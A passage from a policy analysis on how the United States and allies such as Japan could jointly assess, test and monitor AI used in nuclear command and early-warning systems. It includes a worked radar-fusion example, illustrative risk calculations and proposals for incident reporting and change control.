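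1. The guarantor describes the proposed use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk.
2. The guarantor checks whether a simpler upgrade or a change of procedure would do the same job. The Federation of American Scientists recommended this after its 2025 workshop.
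3. The two governments sort the use into one of three groups. The tests for this draw on published work, but the groups are inference.
4. The guarantor tests the software together with the people who will operate it, as a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes.
5. The ally asks questions and suggests conditions. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, wrote a checklist for nuclear-armed states to assess themselves, and hope it will also help other states ask them the right questions. Attaching conditions to the answers is inference.
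6. The guarantor decides, gives reasons if it rejects a condition, and later reports incidents and changes. The 2026 roundtable led to proposals for incident reporting between the US government and AI developers, and for exchanges with allies about testing. Sending incident reports to allies is inference.

### Four tests and three groups

Allies and the guarantor could first consider how close the software's output is to a launch decision. A forecast that a radio relay will fail is many steps away from one, while an attack assessment goes almost directly to the president. They could then compare the time a person has to check the output with the time a proper check takes, because a ten-minute check is useless to a president who has nine minutes to decide.

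The third test is whether an independent source can confirm the output. That source has to use different data and a different model, or one fault could mislead both systems. The last test is whether people can reverse a failure, which is possible when technicians remove a part by mistake but not after a missile launch.

Participants in the 2025 workshop were less worried about AI outputs that people could validate without time pressure. Saltini judges each use by the model's characteristics, its place in or near NC3, and the amount of human control and backup. She also sets a threshold, which is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. Combining these ideas gives a simple rule:

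- A use is excluded if it could start a launch without a new human decision. It is also excluded if a failure could be irreversible and neither a human check nor an independent source is likely to catch it in time.
- A use needs only ordinary testing if it is far from a launch decision, leaves time for checking, has independent confirmation and does only reversible harm.
- Every other use is acceptable only under stated conditions.

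| Use of AI | Distance from a launch decision | Time to check | Independent confirmation | Can people reverse a failure? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment faults | Far | Days | Inspection | Usually | Ordinary testing |
| Flagging network intrusions | Fairly far | Minutes or hours | Network logs | Usually | Ordinary testing, if the software can't cut links |
| Drafting war plans in peacetime | Far in time, but close in effect | Weeks | Planners' own drafts | Until a president uses the plan | Conditions |
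| Combining sensor data into attack assessments | Very close | Minutes | A sensor outside the model | Until a launch | Conditions |
| Routing launch orders | Just after the decision | Seconds | Other routes | Sometimes, by sending the order again | Conditions |
| Writing new strike options during a missile attack | Very close | Almost none | Unlikely | No | Excluded |
| Cancelling an alarm without human approval | Very close | None | Too late to help | Not if the attack is real | Excluded |
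| Launching weapons | The software decides | None | None required | No | Excluded |

Specialists would disagree about some of these entries. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists planning and predictive maintenance as opportunities, while the 2025 workshop put planning among the riskier uses. Timing may partly explain the difference. Planners who have weeks to compare an AI draft with their own can catch many of its mistakes, but they lose that protection if they use the same tool after a missile launch.

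Barring AI from generating new strike options during an attack goes further than the Federation of American Scientists proposes, since it would allow decision support within tight bounds. Software that only helped staff find a page in the book of prepared plans could stay in the group of functions allowed with conditions, because staff could check the page themselves. The excluded group has a partial precedent in Saltini's 2023 call for nuclear-armed states to stop adding high-risk AI models to NC3 until they had agreed on a way to assess them.

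Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that fixed rules can create a false sense of security, because a state could keep a human in the loop, or ban certain kinds of model, and still run a high risk of an accidental launch. They would rather set a safety target and let the operator choose how to meet it, as American regulators increasingly do for nuclear power plants. For NC3, they suggest a target risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year.

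A target like this is useful for attack assessment, because engineers can measure at least some failure rates. It is much less useful for software that would launch weapons by itself, since nobody could test that software in a real nuclear attack. Saltini and Pan accept that regulators still need some fixed rules where they can't define a measurable goal. A ban on automated launches is a good candidate for such a rule, and numerical targets could guide decisions about uses that are allowed only under certain conditions.

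### A worked example: Japanese radar data

Suppose the United States wants to use AI to combine data from its satellites and radars with data from Japanese radars. The software would show American warning officers how many missiles were in flight, where they came from and where they were heading. This example is hypothetical, but the two governments could discuss a real proposal like it in their Extended Deterrence Dialogue.

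The software would be very close to a launch decision, and officers would have only minutes to check it. If every sensor fed the same model, officers would also have no independent confirmation, and the proposal would belong in the excluded group. It could move to the group permitted with conditions if the United States kept at least one type of sensor separate from the model.

| Japan's question | Evidence that would answer it | Condition Japan might seek |
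|---|---|---|
| Can the software raise or cancel an alarm by itself? | Written procedures and a demonstration | An officer must approve both |
| Which sensors stay outside the model? | A diagram of the data flows | Satellite or radar data reach officers separately |
| How often does it raise false alarms? | Years of recorded signals, including Japanese ones | A maximum rate for calm periods and another for tense ones |
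| Does it detect short-range missiles aimed at Japan? | Separate results for each type of missile | A minimum detection rate for each type |
| What if someone corrupts the Japanese data? | Simulated attacks on the software and its operators | The system still works without the Japanese data |
| Do officers notice its mistakes? | Drills with unannounced errors | New drills every year |
| What happens if it fails? | A drill with the software switched off | Officers regularly practise without it |

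The two governments should agree on the pass marks before they see the results, so that they are not tempted to choose marks the software has already met. The Federation of American Scientists suggests testing software with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Japan should insist on this, because rested engineers with plenty of time would probably catch more errors than officers on a night shift.

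A tabletop exercise by Wehsener and colleagues suggests two more conditions. Technical experts in the exercise preferred to treat an AI output as an idea to check, not as confirmation. In the radar example, the software could prompt officers to examine the Japanese data, but its assessment would not count as a second sensor. Players also worried about corrupted data, especially when leaders relied on one system that combined several sources. Some suggested going back to the last trusted dataset but were unsure whether this was technically feasible. Japan could ask American engineers to test such a rollback in a drill.

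Saltini and Pan propose using an event tree, which starts with an error and follows it past each safeguard. For the radar software, the calculation might be:

**Accidental launches per year = false attack reports per year × chance that the backup system misses the error × chance that officers miss it × chance that leaders then launch**

The figures in this table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the software produces two false attack reports a year and that leaders who receive a false report launch 1 time in 1,000.

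| Arrangement | Backup misses the error | Officers miss the error | Chance of an accidental launch per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent backup, enough time to check | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 million |
| Independent backup, rushed officers | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Backup uses the same model | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

Even the best arrangement would fail to meet the target of 1 in 10 million. But the totals deserve little confidence. To be 95% confident that officers miss fewer than 1 error in 100, the military would need about 300 drills without a miss, which is possible. Showing that leaders would launch on fewer than 1 in 1,000 false reports would take about 3,000 drills, and presidents do not have time for that.

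The comparison between arrangements is more reliable, because every row uses the same guess about leaders. Whatever the true figure is, an accidental launch in this example is 50 times as likely with a backup that shares the model as with an independent one. Japan could therefore press for an independent backup even if nobody could calculate the overall risk.

If the answers were unsatisfactory, Japan could refuse to raise the alert level of its own forces because of an AI assessment alone. It could also refuse to host the software or new data links, or give American engineers recordings for testing but withhold live data. Withholding live data would give Japan the most bargaining power but also carry the most risk, since the United States might then get a poorer view of missiles heading for Japan. It would make sense to start with the alert level, which Japan controls anyway. None of these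 refusals would stop the United States from using the software with its own sensors.

South Korea and Japan might want different conditions. For a similar problem with conventional autonomous weapons, Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, proposes that allies declare their limits in advance and that a shared system follow the strictest one, record which limit it applied, and be tested on such disagreements in exercises. This would work for a rule about whether software may raise an alarm by itself. It would not settle how sensitive the alarm should be, because no single setting minimizes both false alarms and missed attacks. Seoul and Tokyo would have to bargain over the setting, or the United States could show each ally the results at the setting that ally prefers.

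### What the guarantor can share

The table below shows what allies could receive and what the guarantor could keep secret. This division is mostly inference, although Wehsener and colleagues list shared test standards, alliance-wide practices and joint crisis teams among possible confidence-building measures.

| Subject | What allies could receive | What the guarantor could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
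| Categories of use | What the software does and what it may not do | Suppliers, locations and code |
| Test standards | Methods, pass marks and general results | Signals that fool the software |
| Incident notices | The kind of error, how long it lasted and whether any forces reacted | The exact weakness |
| Fallback procedures | How officers work without the software and how often they practise | Timings that would help an attacker |
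| Joint exercises | Experience of a simulated AI failure | Real war plans |

The risk of sharing results depends on how detailed they are. If Washington told Tokyo that the software had detected at least 98% of recorded missile launches, an enemy who stole the report would learn little of use. But an enemy who stole a list of the missed launches, with their angles and the weather, could work out much of how to avoid detection.

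Technical experts told Wehsener and colleagues that governments could be open about test standards without revealing sensitive methods. Others in the study warned that sharing too much about testing would help adversaries improve their own systems. That risk is less worrying for early warning because, as Schelling argued, a state can benefit when its rival's early warning improves.

Japan could also test the software without looking inside it. Japanese officers could bring radar recordings to an American facility and withhold the correct answers so that the Americans could not tune the software to the test. American engineers would run the recordings through the software, and the two teams would then count the errors together to show Japan how well it handled Japanese data. Wehsener and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge methods, which use cryptography to prove a claim about software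 without revealing the software.

Bureaucracy may be a bigger obstacle than technology. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study by a Georgetown University research centre, found that the main obstacles to using AI decision support with allies were political or bureaucratic, including conflicting secrecy rules and a lack of trust. But NATO approved the security of its version of Maven, an American AI platform for military operations, in a year, while the process can take 18 months on American networks. This is encouraging, though Maven supports conventional operations, and software on a secure network can still produce bad judgements.

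### Changes after approval

An approval should cover one version of the software for one purpose. Otherwise, a tool bought to filter radar noise might gradually take on attack assessment without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and new authorisation before a tool moved to a riskier function. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a project with two American organisations, uses the word more broadly for any specific measure that prevents the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations. The partners plan to draw up a menu of such measures and test them in tabletop exercises.

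For the radar software, the two governments could treat changes as follows. The deadlines are only suggestions.

| Change | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Security fix that should not affect the results | Install it, then tell Japan within 30 days |
| Retrained model, new data source or different alarm threshold | Repeat the agreed tests and give Japan the results before using the new version |
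| New function | Start the whole procedure again |
| Emergency repair | Install it at once, tell Japan within three days and complete the tests within 30 |

Retraining needs particular care because it can improve a system's overall accuracy while making it worse at one important task. Suppose the old version detected 880 of 900 recorded long-range missiles and 95 of 100 short-range ones, and the new version detects 895 of the long-range missiles and 85 of the short-range ones. The overall detection rate has risen from 97.5% to 98%, but the system now misses three times as many of the short-range missiles that threaten Japan. If the agreement set a minimum detection rate for each type, Japan could object before the new version entered service.

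Software can also become less accurate without an update, which engineers call drift. If North Korea introduced a missile that burns a different fuel, a model trained on older launches might not recognise it. The United States should therefore repeat the tests at least once a year and after any major change in a rival's missiles, even if the code hasn't changed.

Incident notices would show how the software performs between tests. If an error changed the alert level of any forces, Washington could tell Tokyo within hours. It could also send a monthly summary of errors that officers had caught. In the urgent notice, Washington should also say whether a rival might have detected the change, since Japan might have to deal with the reaction. The two governments should decide in advance what counts as an incident, because otherwise that judgement would fall to officers who had just made a mistake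 and might be embarrassed by it.

Japan would have similar duties. Saltini warns that errors in systems outside NC3 can spill over into it, and the same applies to allies' systems. If Japan added its own AI to a radar to remove birds and other slow objects from the data, the AI might also remove a slow cruise missile. The American software would then never receive the track, however well it had performed in tests. Japan should give notice of such changes, label data that AI has processed and keep the original readings available.

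An occasional outside review could catch problems that routine tests miss. A fail-safe review examines how a state's nuclear weapons might be used by mistake or without authorization. According to Su and colleagues, the United States carried one out in 2022. They want any future reviews to cover AI failures and information security, and suggest that nuclear-armed states that cooperate closely could develop common ways to assess AI risks. Allies could also submit questions before a review and receive a summary afterwards, although Su and colleagues don't propose this.

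The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office run risk assessments together. Strategic Command knows best how its officers work, but it would have a conflict of interest because it would be judging software it wanted to use. An ally would therefore have another good reason to ask for a reviewer from outside the command.

### When consultation becomes a formality

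Consultation could easily become a series of briefings in which the United States describes a finished system to Japanese officials, and both governments then announce that they consulted closely. One sign of this would be that Japan first heard about the software after the Pentagon had signed the contract and trained its officers.

A joint record of questions, answers and changes would help show whether the consultation was more than a formality. It would be a formality if the United States never changed a design and never gave a reason, or if both governments put every proposed use in the group that needs only ordinary testing. Rejecting Japan's requests on one proposal, or even on several, would not be alarming, because some requests would be impractical.

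An ally can also cause the problem by sending people who lack the expertise to question the results. Participants in the 2026 roundtable said that policymakers often know too little about AI models to write precise rules, while developers often know too little about nuclear operations. If Japan sent only diplomats, they might accept an average detection rate without asking for the rate for short-range missiles. Japan would also need to send radar engineers and experienced warning officers, and give them time to study the results before ministers met.

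Japan should be suspicious if it receives no incident reports for a long time. If software of this kind normally had two reportable errors a year, at random times, the chance of none in three years would be only about 1 in 400. The software might be unusually good, but more likely officers were not reporting errors or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

Members of the Japanese parliament could ask when the government first heard about a proposal, how many of its questions the United States had answered and whether any design had changed. Japanese officials and a few American counterparts could test the reporting system more directly by hiding a known error in exercise data. If the software accepted the error and no notice reached Tokyo by the deadline, they would know the reporting system didn't work.
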